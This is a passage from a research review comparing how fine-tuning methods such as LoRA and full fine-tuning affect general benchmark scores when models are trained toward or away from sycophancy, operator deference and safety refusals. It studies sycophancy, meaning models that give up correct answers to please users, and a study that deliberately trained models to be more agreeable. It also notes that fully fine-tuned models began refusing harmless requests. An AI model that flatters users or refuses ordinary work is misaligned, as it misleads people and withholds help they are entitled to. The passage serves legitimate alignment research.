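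The other four models were affected less, but not in the order this explanation predicts. Gemma 2 2B, the weakest of the five, had the least to lose from a weak teacher, but its score fell by 8.2 points. Gemma 3 27B lost 1.7 points, Gemma 3 4B lost 0.6 and Gemma 2 27B gained 0.4. In the related edit on harmful requests, the older answers came from the previous generation of Google's models. Copies trained on those answers scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU than copies trained on fresh answers.

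Training on a larger model's responses can cause the same kind of damage. Zheng and colleagues collected about 60,000 responses to their prompts from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model many times the size of Qwen3-8B, and used them to fully fine-tune the smaller model. Its MMLU score fell from 80.9% to 68.7% and its MATH-500 score from 93.4% to 79.2%. A second dataset of the same size, limited to responses that had passed an automatic check, did slightly more harm, with scores of 67.9% and 75.8%.

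This comparison is fairer than most because the methods changed the target behaviour by similar amounts. On conflicting instructions, the two imitating copies scored 62.4% and 65.3%, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 63.5%. But MMLU scores fell by at least 12 points after imitation and by only 0.2 points after reinforcement learning. The source of the training text may explain much of this difference. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, which were already fairly probable, whereas imitation also trains it to adopt another model's wording and way of reasoning. The two methods also differed in the amount of text and in how the training corrected mistakes, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

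### Making models more sycophantic

Few researchers have published capability scores for models they trained to agree with users more. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two gpt-oss models and two Qwen3 models on questions in which the user states an opinion and the model endorses it. GPT-5-mini wrote the full responses, so the fine-tuned models were also learning to imitate another model. The team then tested the models on all 57 MMLU subjects and found no substantial loss compared with models trained on other datasets, such as examples of secure and insecure code.

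That comparison gives some evidence about whether sycophancy itself causes a loss, since it sets one kind of narrow training against others. It is less useful for measuring the total loss, because all of the datasets might have lowered the score. Baek and colleagues show the MMLU results only in a chart, and they don't report how much more often the models agreed with users after training. Maiya and colleagues, whose personas included a sycophantic one, also found little effect on common benchmarks.

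MMLU is a weak test of changes to deference because its questions contain no user opinion, so a model that agrees with everything can score as well as before. Results from anti-sycophancy training are also not enough to show whether training a model to agree lowers its benchmark scores. A model that learns to agree has to write arguments for whatever the user believes, including false claims, which a model doesn't practice when it is trained to stand firm.

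### Edits with little or no capability testing

Some methods change only a small part of the model to limit side effects. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to remove sycophancy from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by training about 3% of the neurons in certain layers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features, to find the neurons that best predicted sycophantic answers. They froze everything else and penalised KL divergence from the original model.

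These precautions may well protect capability, but O'Brien and colleagues ran no general benchmark to check. They warn that it is easy to train a small set of neurons too much and cause catastrophic forgetting. The effect on sycophancy was mixed. The smaller model's rate of choosing the sycophantic answer fell from 91.3% to 50.0% on questions about language research and from 90.4% to 50.2% on philosophy, but it rose from 50.2% to 79.6% on politics.

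A model that picked at random between two options would also score about 50%. A capability test would help show whether the edited model had stopped deferring or stopped understanding the questions.

A model's sycophancy score can improve while its accuracy falls. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured sycophancy as the share of true-or-false questions on which a model changed its answer after hearing the user's opinion. In one of their runs, the model collapsed and gave the same answer to every question. Because its answer never changed, its sycophancy score improved by 24 points, while its accuracy under pressure fell by 25.

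The main run did not collapse. It cut changed answers from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. Without the user's opinion, accuracy fell by two points, but this was only two questions out of 100. The study included no general benchmark.

### Multiple choice and maths

Whether an edit looks harmless can depend on the benchmark. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) describes fine-tuning against sycophancy in three models that take spoken input. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.68 points across 12 pairs of model and test, but the results varied by subject. GSM8K scores fell on all three models, by 2.1 to 2.5 points, while MMLU scores rose by about 1.5 points on two and fell by 2.2 on the third. The GSM8K falls could be chance, but they are in line with Chen and colleagues' larger drop on the same maths test.

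The contrast between benchmarks is sharper for an edit that doesn't involve fine-tuning. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) reports the results of subtracting a fixed sycophancy signal from the activations of three models as they ran. The models kept between 92% and 99% of their original MMLU scores but only 65% to 75% of their GSM8K scores, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage.

Answer length is a likely reason. An MMLU answer can be a single letter, whereas a maths problem takes several steps, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong. If a problem takes ten steps and an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%, the chance of getting all ten right falls from about 90% to 74%.

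MMLU scores can also barely change when an edit goes wrong. When Irpan and colleagues applied DPO to Gemini, the model became much more sycophantic, avoiding the user's wrong option only 73.0% of the time, down from 86.0%. Its MMLU score changed by only 0.7 points.

### The results side by side

The table gives changes in percentage points unless it says otherwise. Where a study covers several models, it shows the range.

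| Study | Intended direction | Method | Change in target behaviour | Change in general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues, token version | Less deference to users | Fine-tuning on the model's own answers | Avoids wrong suggestion: +3.2 to +12.8 | MMLU −1.2 to +1.8 |
| Irpan and colleagues, activation version | Less deference to users | Matching internal activations | Avoids wrong suggestion: +0.7 to +15.1 | MMLU −2.5 to +1.9 |
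| Irpan and colleagues, older answers | Less deference to users | Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers | Avoids wrong suggestion: −4.6 to +12.9 | MMLU −23.9 to +0.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-13B | Less deference to users | Full fine-tuning | Keeps correct answer: +65.2 | GSM8K −8.6 |
| *Hearing is Believing?* | Less deference to users | Supervised fine-tuning | Sycophancy fell | Average −0.7; GSM8K −2.1 to −2.5 |
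| Mytsyk and colleagues, main run | Less deference to users | Reinforcement learning with LoRA | Changed answers: −19 | None run; −2 on its own questions |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Less deference to users | Training about 3% of neurons | Mixed | None run |
| Guo and colleagues | More deference to operators | Reinforcement learning | Average of 16 tests: +10.0 | GPQA 0; AIME +1; chat win rate −5 |
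| Zheng and colleagues, five models | More deference to operators | Reinforcement learning | Conflicting instructions: +1.5 to +22.9 | MMLU −0.4 to +4.8; MATH-500 −0.6 to +2.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | More deference to operators | Full fine-tuning on another model's answers | Conflicting instructions: +15.9 to +18.8 | MMLU −12.2 to −13.0; MATH-500 −14.2 to −17.6 |
| Baek and colleagues | More deference to users | Supervised fine-tuning | No figure | MMLU: no substantial loss against other datasets |

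Only one of these eight studies was designed to make models more deferential to users, and its results are the least precise. The two obedience studies train models to defer more to operators but to resist users who contradict those operators. The table therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how much capability a chatbot could lose when a developer makes it firmer, but little about the loss when an attacker makes it more compliant.

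The developers also decided which benchmark results to publish. A team that runs ten tests and reports four can leave out the worst results without stating anything false. Guo and colleagues did publish two scores that fell, both from tests that few other studies use. If they had reported only the science and maths results, the edit would have appeared to cause no capability loss.

A wider set of tests and a control both help. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) covers reading comprehension, factual recall and code generation, though it edits models by pruning, which sets selected weights to zero without further training. Performance stayed close to the original when the researchers pruned the weights that support sycophancy, and also when they pruned random weights as a control. However, the models without their sycophancy weights revised their answers less often when an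 outside source gave them new information.

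## Does LoRA preserve more than full fine-tuning?

In most published comparisons, LoRA has preserved more of a model's other abilities than full fine-tuning has. In experiments on sycophancy and safety refusals, full fine-tuning often lowered a model's score by eight points or more on at least one benchmark, while LoRA rarely lowered a score by more than four. But the training runs usually also differed in other ways, such as the learning rate, and the gap often shrinks or disappears when researchers remove those differences.

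### A direct test on sycophancy

The most direct test is still the 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with their own method, pinpoint tuning. Pinpoint tuning first identifies the attention heads that make the model give in to the user, then trains only those. Attention heads are small units that each select information from the earlier text and pass it on.

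They used path patching to measure each head's influence. They ran the model on a dialogue that ends with the user's objection and recorded every head's output, then did the same with a near-copy in which the user says "I do think that's right. Are you sure?" They then reran the first dialogue with one head's output replaced by its output from the second, holding all the other heads fixed. If an apology became less likely, that head had been contributing to it.

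Only about 4% of Llama-2-13B's 1,600 heads had a noticeable effect. As a check, Chen and colleagues disabled the influential heads one after another by replacing their outputs with averages, and the model's apology rate fell from 100% to 18%. They then trained the top 64 heads and froze everything else, so training could change only 168 million of the 13 billion weights. The results below are percentages.

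| Llama-2-13B Chat | Keeps a right answer when challenged | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.89 | 33.89 | 64.24 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.06 | 25.32 | 60.92 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 79.66 | 37.91 | 65.98 |
| Pinpoint tuning, 64 heads | 86.72 | 35.48 | 65.33 |
| LoRA on the same 64 heads | 86.21 | 36.92 | 66.72 |

LoRA scored 12.6 points higher than full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a gap far too large to be chance on a maths test of 1,319 questions. LoRA changed the target behaviour slightly less, which might explain a little of its advantage. A smaller change in behaviour can't explain the advantage of pinpoint tuning, which made the model firmer than full fine-tuning did and still left its maths score intact.

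The choice of benchmark mattered as much as the choice of method. Full fine-tuning changed the same model's MMLU score by only 0.05 points, so a developer checking MMLU alone would have had no reason to prefer LoRA. StrategyQA, in contrast, may overstate the capability loss, since Mistral-7B's collapse on it after full fine-tuning was probably a formatting failure. Pinpoint tuning avoided the collapse, and Mistral scored 66.72%.

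The 84.06% in the table also makes full fine-tuning look more successful than it was. Chen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the edited model first answered correctly, and there were fewer of these after fine-tuning. The original model's accuracy fell from 48.96% before the challenge to 30.34% after it, while the fully fine-tuned model's fell from 34.27% to 32.12%. The fine-tuned model kept its answers when challenged, but it was hardly more likely than the original to end with a correct one. With pinpoint tuning, accuracy was 46.99% before the challenge and 47.55% after it.

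The training data may have caused some of the capability loss. Some of the dialogues open with a deliberately wrong answer so that the assistant can apologise for it later. If the model was trained on that opening turn, it was also trained to answer incorrectly.

It isn't clear that choosing the right heads protected the model. When Chen and colleagues trained 64 randomly picked heads, in five separate draws, the model kept 74.05% of its right answers on average. This edit was weaker than the one to the selected heads, but the model's first answers were slightly more accurate, at 49.49% correct. They didn't report a maths score for the random heads, so the comparison is incomplete.

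Another of their tests shows that changing few weights doesn't in itself preserve capability. They took the fully fine-tuned model, undid a random 98.71% of its weight changes and enlarged the rest to compensate. The GSM8K score barely recovered, reaching 26.91%. Restricting the changes that training can make to the weights seems to be what helps, and both LoRA and pinpoint tuning do this.

### Larger tests on safety refusals

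Most later comparisons of the two methods concern a related edit, training a model to refuse harmful requests. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained four chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), each paired with a safe response. Each cell of the table lists the percentage scores of the original, fully fine-tuned and LoRA models, in that order.

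| Model | MMLU | MATH-500 | Jailbreaks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 / 67.2 / 69.5 | 71.2 / 60.4 / 70.2 | 40.05 / 0.05 / 7.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.5 / 45.2 / 73.3 | 74.8 / 59.4 / 71.0 | 29.55 / 0.10 / 6.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.5 / 9.3 / 53.5 | 45.8 / 32.6 / 45.6 | 18.30 / 0.05 / 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.8 / 6.3 / 53.4 | 10.0 / 0.4 / 12.6 | 56.70 / 0.00 / 7.15 |

Two of the MMLU scores after full fine-tuning are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so lost knowledge alone can't explain them. When Mou and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models often refused harmless requests. Their scoring also required the final answer to start with the correct option. The fully fine-tuned Llama scored 9.3% on MMLU but still solved 66.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 68.6% before. It had evidently kept much of its ability, but fine-tuning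 had made it refuse to answer or fail to follow the format. LoRA largely avoided this problem, which is an advantage for users, but the table overstates how much capability it preserved.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested 7, 8 and 14 billion parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The training data paired harmful requests with a short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The researchers fully fine-tuned one copy of each model for 5 epochs (passes through the data) and trained another with LoRA for 10 epochs, at rank 1 and only in the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

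Both methods made the models about equally safe. Full fine-tuning lowered their scores on competition maths, science questions and programming, while the LoRA copies scored close to the originals. With LoRA, the 14B model did slightly worse on programming, the 8B model did slightly worse on maths, and the 7B model improved slightly. The fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer the programming tests, so here too part of the drop came from unwillingness rather than inability.

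Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 was enough, since higher ranks gave no better balance of safety and reasoning and did worse on competition maths. They also found that training only the middle third of the 14B model's layers lost little or nothing compared with training them all. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, however, very low ranks did relatively more damage, and their 14B model did best at rank 16. So neither result gives a general rule for choosing the rank.

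### Why low rank might protect a model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a model much simpler than a neural network, a single matrix W that turns an input into a prediction. The old task represents reasoning, the new task represents refusal, and each has its own correct matrix. Inputs for one task are perpendicular to inputs for the other. Training starts with W equal to the old task's correct matrix, Θ_old.

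The new task's data contain a little noise in the directions that the old task uses. Any weight that W has in those directions turns this noise into error, so full fine-tuning run to completion removes all of that weight. The model then performs the new task perfectly, but its error on the old task is at least C, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

A rank-r update can't erase that much. If the new task needs r_new directions, only the excess rank, Δ = r − r_new, is free to damage the old task. Provided that r is at least r_new and the new task's signal is strong enough, the old task's error satisfies

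error ≤ C × Δ/d

apart from a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks. Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the old task, which is roughly the number of directions over which it spreads. (To calculate it, take the strength of each direction in Θ_old, add up the squares, and divide by the largest square.) For example, if the rank is 4 and the new task needs only one direction, the excess is 3. An old task with d = 100 then has an error of at most 3% of C, while one with d = 5 could have an error of up to 60%.

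The theory also implies that a rank-r update can't fit a new task that spreads over many more than r directions. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability worth protecting is complex.

This explains the damage from long training better than the damage from a brief fine-tune. In the same equations, full fine-tuning learns the new task at a rate that depends on the square of the signal's strength, and erases the old task at a rate that depends on the square of the noise's strength. If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, training has removed less than 5% of the old matrix by the time it has learned 99% of the new one, so a developer who stopped there would lose very little even with full fine-tuning.

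Xue and Mirzasoleiman also looked for a case where LoRA should fail. They gave refusal training to a small chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and measured its ability to follow instructions, which they expected to have a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning. LoRA no longer offered a good balance between safety and usefulness. This fits the theory, but they didn't measure the dimension of either ability. Mou and colleagues' models were also trained to follow instructions, but LoRA barely changed their conversation quality. On a ten-point scale, Qwen2.5-7B went from 7.65 to 7.64 and Llama from 7.43 to 7.31, so the 1.5B model's small size may better explain the failure.

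Mou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation based on singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. They compared the eight strongest input directions of the fine-tuning update with the eight strongest of the original matrix, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The closest pairs usually scored below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts the refusal behaviour in a separate subspace, where it doesn't interfere with the model's existing abilities.

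That may give LoRA too much credit. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, typically have a similarity of about 0.016, and the closest of thousands of pairs would have a similarity several times higher. A maximum below 0.1 is therefore not much higher than chance. The update may be unrelated to the strongest directions of the original matrix. It can't be perpendicular to all the original directions, because together they span most or all of the space.

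Their measurements of the model's activations are more convincing. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it shifted the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreak prompts. An edit that barely changes the activations on ordinary text should do little harm to ordinary abilities, even if it changes the weights a lot.

LoRA doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its general performance with every kind of training data. When Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 4,000 examples from finance or programming, general performance fell more than it did after refusal training. Adding refusal seems to reduce general performance unusually little.

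### From refusal to deference

Deference may need a higher rank than refusal. A model can refuse well by recognising a harmful request and giving a standard reply. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier research finding that a single direction in a model's activations controlled refusal, which would explain why rank 1 was enough. To defer well, a model has to compare the user's claim with its own answer and judge whether the user has given a good reason to change it. That probably takes more than one direction, although judging by Chen and colleagues' 64 heads, the simpler habit of apologising when challenged is also fairly compact.

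The side effects also differ. A model that refuses too much will refuse benchmark questions, so its scores collapse. A model that has become too stubborn, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment, may show the damage only when someone gives it evidence. Refusal studies therefore probably overstate the benchmark losses from a deference edit and miss the losses most specific to it.

### Learning less and forgetting less

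The broadest comparison of the two methods is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), though it does not cover safety or deference. The team trained Llama-2-7B on programming or maths, using LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

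In programming, LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning. After training on question-and-answer data, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on the three tests and the rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. The rank-64 model also learned less, solving 41.7% of the HumanEval problems after four epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. But at rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less, so its advantage there wasn't just a result of learning less.

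The result was different for maths, where rank-256 LoRA forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, with final averages of 56.7% and 55.9%. On the question-and-answer data, full fine-tuning forgot slightly less for the same improvement in maths. Biderman and colleagues were therefore cautious about claiming that the two methods offer fundamentally different trade-offs.

These experiments were far larger than a typical deference edit. The longest programming run processed over a billion tokens, while Chen and colleagues' full fine-tune of Llama-2-13B took 120 steps of 32 dialogues each, or 3,840 in total. A small edit gives either method less opportunity to cause forgetting. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that LoRA and full fine-tuning caused about equal forgetting when models were trained on translation. It suggests that this was because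 the models could already translate well, so the training didn't have to change them much. A chat model can already maintain its position or defer to the user, so by the same reasoning the choice of method might matter less for deference than for programming.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also cause a kind of damage that full fine-tuning mostly avoids. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular value decompositions of weight matrices before and after training. After full fine-tuning, the ten strongest directions in each matrix nearly always matched directions in the original, but after LoRA some of the strongest were new. The researchers call these new directions intruder dimensions, defined as directions whose similarity to every direction in the original matrix falls below a chosen threshold.

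To find out whether these directions cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. If the intruder has strength σ, output direction u and input direction v, the adjusted matrix is

W_adjusted = W' + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

where λ = 1 leaves the trained matrix W' unchanged and λ = 0 removes the intruder. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on maths with rank-256 LoRA, setting λ to 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%. When they weakened original directions of similar strength instead, forgetting got worse. This is good evidence that the intruders caused part of the forgetting and contributed little to the new skill.

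LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments, even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. But at high learning rates, LoRA produced more intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning did. Keeping the scaling constant α fixed at 8, instead of setting it to twice the rank, also made LoRA forget more at the same accuracy.

The last exception came when RoBERTa-base was trained on six tasks in sequence, with each LoRA update merged into the weights before the next task began. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and the model trained with LoRA lost its earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one. This matters for developers who repeatedly fine-tune a model to correct its deference.

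The evidence on repeated training is mixed, though. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar experiment with BERT, another small, older model. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA's average accuracy at the end was 59.5%, five points below full fine-tuning's, so it had learned less that could be forgotten. When Mou and colleagues added refusal training in three successive rounds of LoRA, both models' MMLU scores fell by less than a point. Those rounds all taught the same kind of behaviour, so they resemble repeated deference edits more closely than six unrelated tasks do.

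Research on intruder dimensions attributes forgetting to unfamiliar directions in the weights, while Mou and colleagues argue that such directions prevent it. Both explanations can be right, because a new direction's effect depends on how strong it is and how often ordinary text activates it. A direction that responds mainly to jailbreak prompts will be harmless on a maths test, but an equally unfamiliar one that responds to most text will interfere with most tasks. Neither weight analysis can distinguish these cases without running the model on ordinary text.

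### Were the comparisons fair?

In Mou and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning cut successful jailbreaks almost to zero on every model, while LoRA left between 6% and 8% on three of the four. Part of LoRA's advantage on those three probably comes from changing the target behaviour less. The two methods' jailbreak rates were closest on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.05% for full fine-tuning and 0.45% for LoRA. On that model, full fine-tuning lost 13.2 points on MATH-500 and LoRA lost 0.2.

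Their other runs include some closer matches. In the experiment with successive rounds, they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by DPO, a form of preference training. After the second round, the two copies of Qwen2.5-7B were about equally safe, with jailbreaks succeeding 21.7% of the time against the LoRA copy and 22.9% against the fully fine-tuned one. They also scored about the same on MMLU (70.0% and 70.2%) and MATH-500 (70.4% and 69.6%). Because the training methods differed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA, but it shows that full fine-tuning can do little damage to capabilities.

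LoRA has also preserved more capability than full fine-tuning when it changed the behaviour more. Mou and colleagues fully fine-tuned another copy of the same Qwen model on the refusal data mixed with 12,000 general examples, which were meant to protect its abilities. That copy was less safe than the LoRA copy on all three safety tests, yet it scored 61.4% on MATH-500, compared with 70.2% for the LoRA copy. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the general examples, so this loss may be another case of the damage caused by imitating another model's answers.

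*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports a closer match on factual knowledge, with LoRA giving no protection against forgetting when it learned about as much as full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on four sets of questions, with the same learning rate and number of epochs for both methods. Across the four sets, the model learned 549 new answers and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with LoRA.

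The learning rate is a bigger problem than the size of the edit. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues used that ratio, and they chose their full fine-tuning rate after seeing that higher rates caused severe forgetting. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a single rate for both methods, 50 times the one Mou and colleagues chose for full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's fully fine-tuned models may have lost so much reasoning ability because their learning rate was too high.

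Chen and colleagues' results on a second model family suggest the same. They fully fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, to resist challenges. Afterwards the models kept between 81% and 90% of their right answers, about as many as the Llama models did. But their GSM8K scores changed by less than a point, while the Llama models lost between 4 and 10 points. Pinpoint tuning did no better on this test, with losses of 0.2 to 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust. They also trained the Qwen models at a learning rate five to ten times lower, which could explain the difference just as well.

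*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) tests the effect of the learning rate more systematically. When the researchers compared the methods only at the rate where each learned best, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. When they also allowed lower rates, they could always find a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned more and forgotten less than LoRA. They used the same type of optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) as in the model's original training, so the result may not hold for every setup.

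The wrong learning rate can put LoRA at a disadvantage too. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to detect unsafe prompts, with 15 runs of each method. Full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points at conventional rates. When the same search chose both rates, LoRA led by 0.4 points, which is too little to matter. They measured accuracy on the new task, not forgetting, but a two-point gap is as large as many of the side effects that researchers attribute to a deference edit. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) measures forgetting in LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods. LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, but it forgot most in one of the others, where the search had picked an unusually high rate for it.

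The number of training steps is less of a concern, because the restricted methods mostly trained for longer. Chen and colleagues trained the selected heads in Llama-2-13B for twice as many steps as the full model, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave LoRA twice as many epochs. Longer training usually causes more forgetting, so the extra steps can't explain why these models lost less. Chen and colleagues don't give a learning rate or step count for LoRA itself, so readers can't check either one for the only direct comparison on sycophancy.

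### Choosing a method for a deference edit

LoRA is still the better starting point for a developer. It usually does less damage when nobody has carefully tuned the training, and the worst results in this literature came from full fine-tuning. A developer who prefers full fine-tuning can probably get similar results by lowering the learning rate and stopping early. Either way, they should compare the two methods at the same level of firmness and not rely on multiple-choice tests alone.

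There is less evidence about edits that make a model more deferential. Chen and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a single model from 2023, and they were trying to reduce deference. Maiya and colleagues found little benchmark loss after training a sycophantic persona with LoRA, but that result doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have caused more.

A very low rank could also cause a problem that none of these capability tests would detect. According to Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory, a rank-1 update can learn only a behaviour that needs very few directions. It might therefore learn "never back down" but not "back down only when the user has evidence", which may need more directions. If so, a low-rank edit could leave a model's maths and general knowledge intact while teaching it to hold its position even against evidence. Researchers could test this by training the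 same model at several ranks and using Ma and colleagues' separate measures of resisting pressure and accepting evidence.

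## What predicts the size of the loss?

A developer who could predict how much capability an edit will remove could avoid the worst training runs without testing every edited copy on dozens of benchmarks. Researchers have proposed several predictors, including the learning rate, the distance the weights move and the KL divergence between the edited model and the original. KL divergence predicts the loss fairly well across runs on one task but poorly across different tasks. Weight distance predicts it poorly even on one task. Almost all of this evidence comes from teaching models new tasks, such as chemistry or tool use, rather than from deference edits.

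### KL divergence on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence D(original‖edited), measured on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting whatever the training method. A developer can compute it during training without deciding which old abilities to test.

In one study, researchers trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning. As the reinforcement learning copies improved on the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised copies improved as much but lost many of their old skills. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports the same pattern. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning cut a model's MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 30.6%.

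To look for a cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller network that they could train hundreds of times. It had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. The network could label an even digit with any even number and still be correct, so it could get a perfect score in many ways.

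The relationship between forgetting and KL divergence followed the same curve for both training methods, and that curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, and changes in the activations for 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

They also calculated which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence from the original model, and used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning protects old skills because the final model stays close to the original, and that supervised fine-tuning can do the same with the right data.

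### Why a model's own samples keep the divergence small

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model ideally ends up giving only rewarded responses, in the same proportions as before. If p(y) is the original probability of a response y, and p(S) is the total probability of all the responses that earn the reward, the new probability of each rewarded response is

q(y) = p(y)/p(S)

and the divergence from the original is

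D(q‖p) = −log p(S)

No other way of always earning the reward has a smaller divergence in this direction.

For example, suppose a user objects to a correct answer. The original model gives in 80% of the time, defends its answer briefly 15% of the time and defends it at length 5% of the time. If it were rewarded for standing firm, it would ideally defend its answer briefly 75% of the time and at length 25% of the time, for a divergence of 1.61. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's replies might teach it a style of defence that the original used once in a thousand replies. If the model learned to use that style every time, the divergence would be 6.91.

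This theory concerns D(edited‖original), but D(original‖edited) predicted forgetting best. The difference may not matter much, since D(edited‖original) also accounted for 93% of the variation in the small network's forgetting.

Before training, a developer could use the formula to calculate the minimum divergence an edit requires, which might predict the loss. The more often a model already behaves as desired, the less it has to change. Llama-2-13B kept 18.89% of its right answers when challenged, so training it to keep all of them would require an average divergence of at least about 1.67. A model that already kept 80% might need only 0.22. Nobody has tested whether this minimum predicts the capability lost in a deference edit.

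The size of the loss also depends on when the model writes its training samples. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran two passes of supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model, and the model still forgot a great deal. When they collected new answers from the current model at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing. Irpan and colleagues' token version of consistency training also used answers from the model before fine-tuning, yet it lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.2 points. One reason may be that they chose their learning rates partly by checking MMLU.

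### Where KL divergence fails

Chen, Razin and colleagues also tested whether KL divergence predicts forgetting, and found a correlation of only 0.52. KL divergence therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting (0.52 squared), compared with 71% in *RL's Razor*. They trained 18 copies of two small models on instruction-following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each cell below gives the KL divergence on the new task, followed by the average number of points lost on other tasks.

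| Model and training | Instruction-following | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, original model's answers | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, larger model's answers | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reinforcement learning | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original model's answers | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
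| Qwen2.5-1.5B, larger model's answers | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Much of KL divergence's weakness as a predictor comes from pooling three very different tasks. A divergence of 70.6 on Countdown came with no loss, while a divergence of 3.0 on MMLU came with a loss of 14 points. Within instruction-following, KL divergence correctly ranks all six copies by size of loss.

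But KL divergence can't reliably predict which of two kinds of supervised fine-tuning will cause the larger loss. In six pairs, the same model was trained on the same task with either its own earlier answers or a larger model's. In four of them, the copy with the larger divergence lost less. So KL divergence mainly separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, which a developer can tell apart without measuring anything. Chen, Razin and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the inconsistency could be noise.

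A related edit gave a more worrying result. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Gemma 3 12B with its refusals removed had a KL divergence of only 0.10 from the original, but its score on GPQA Diamond was 27.8% lower in relative terms.

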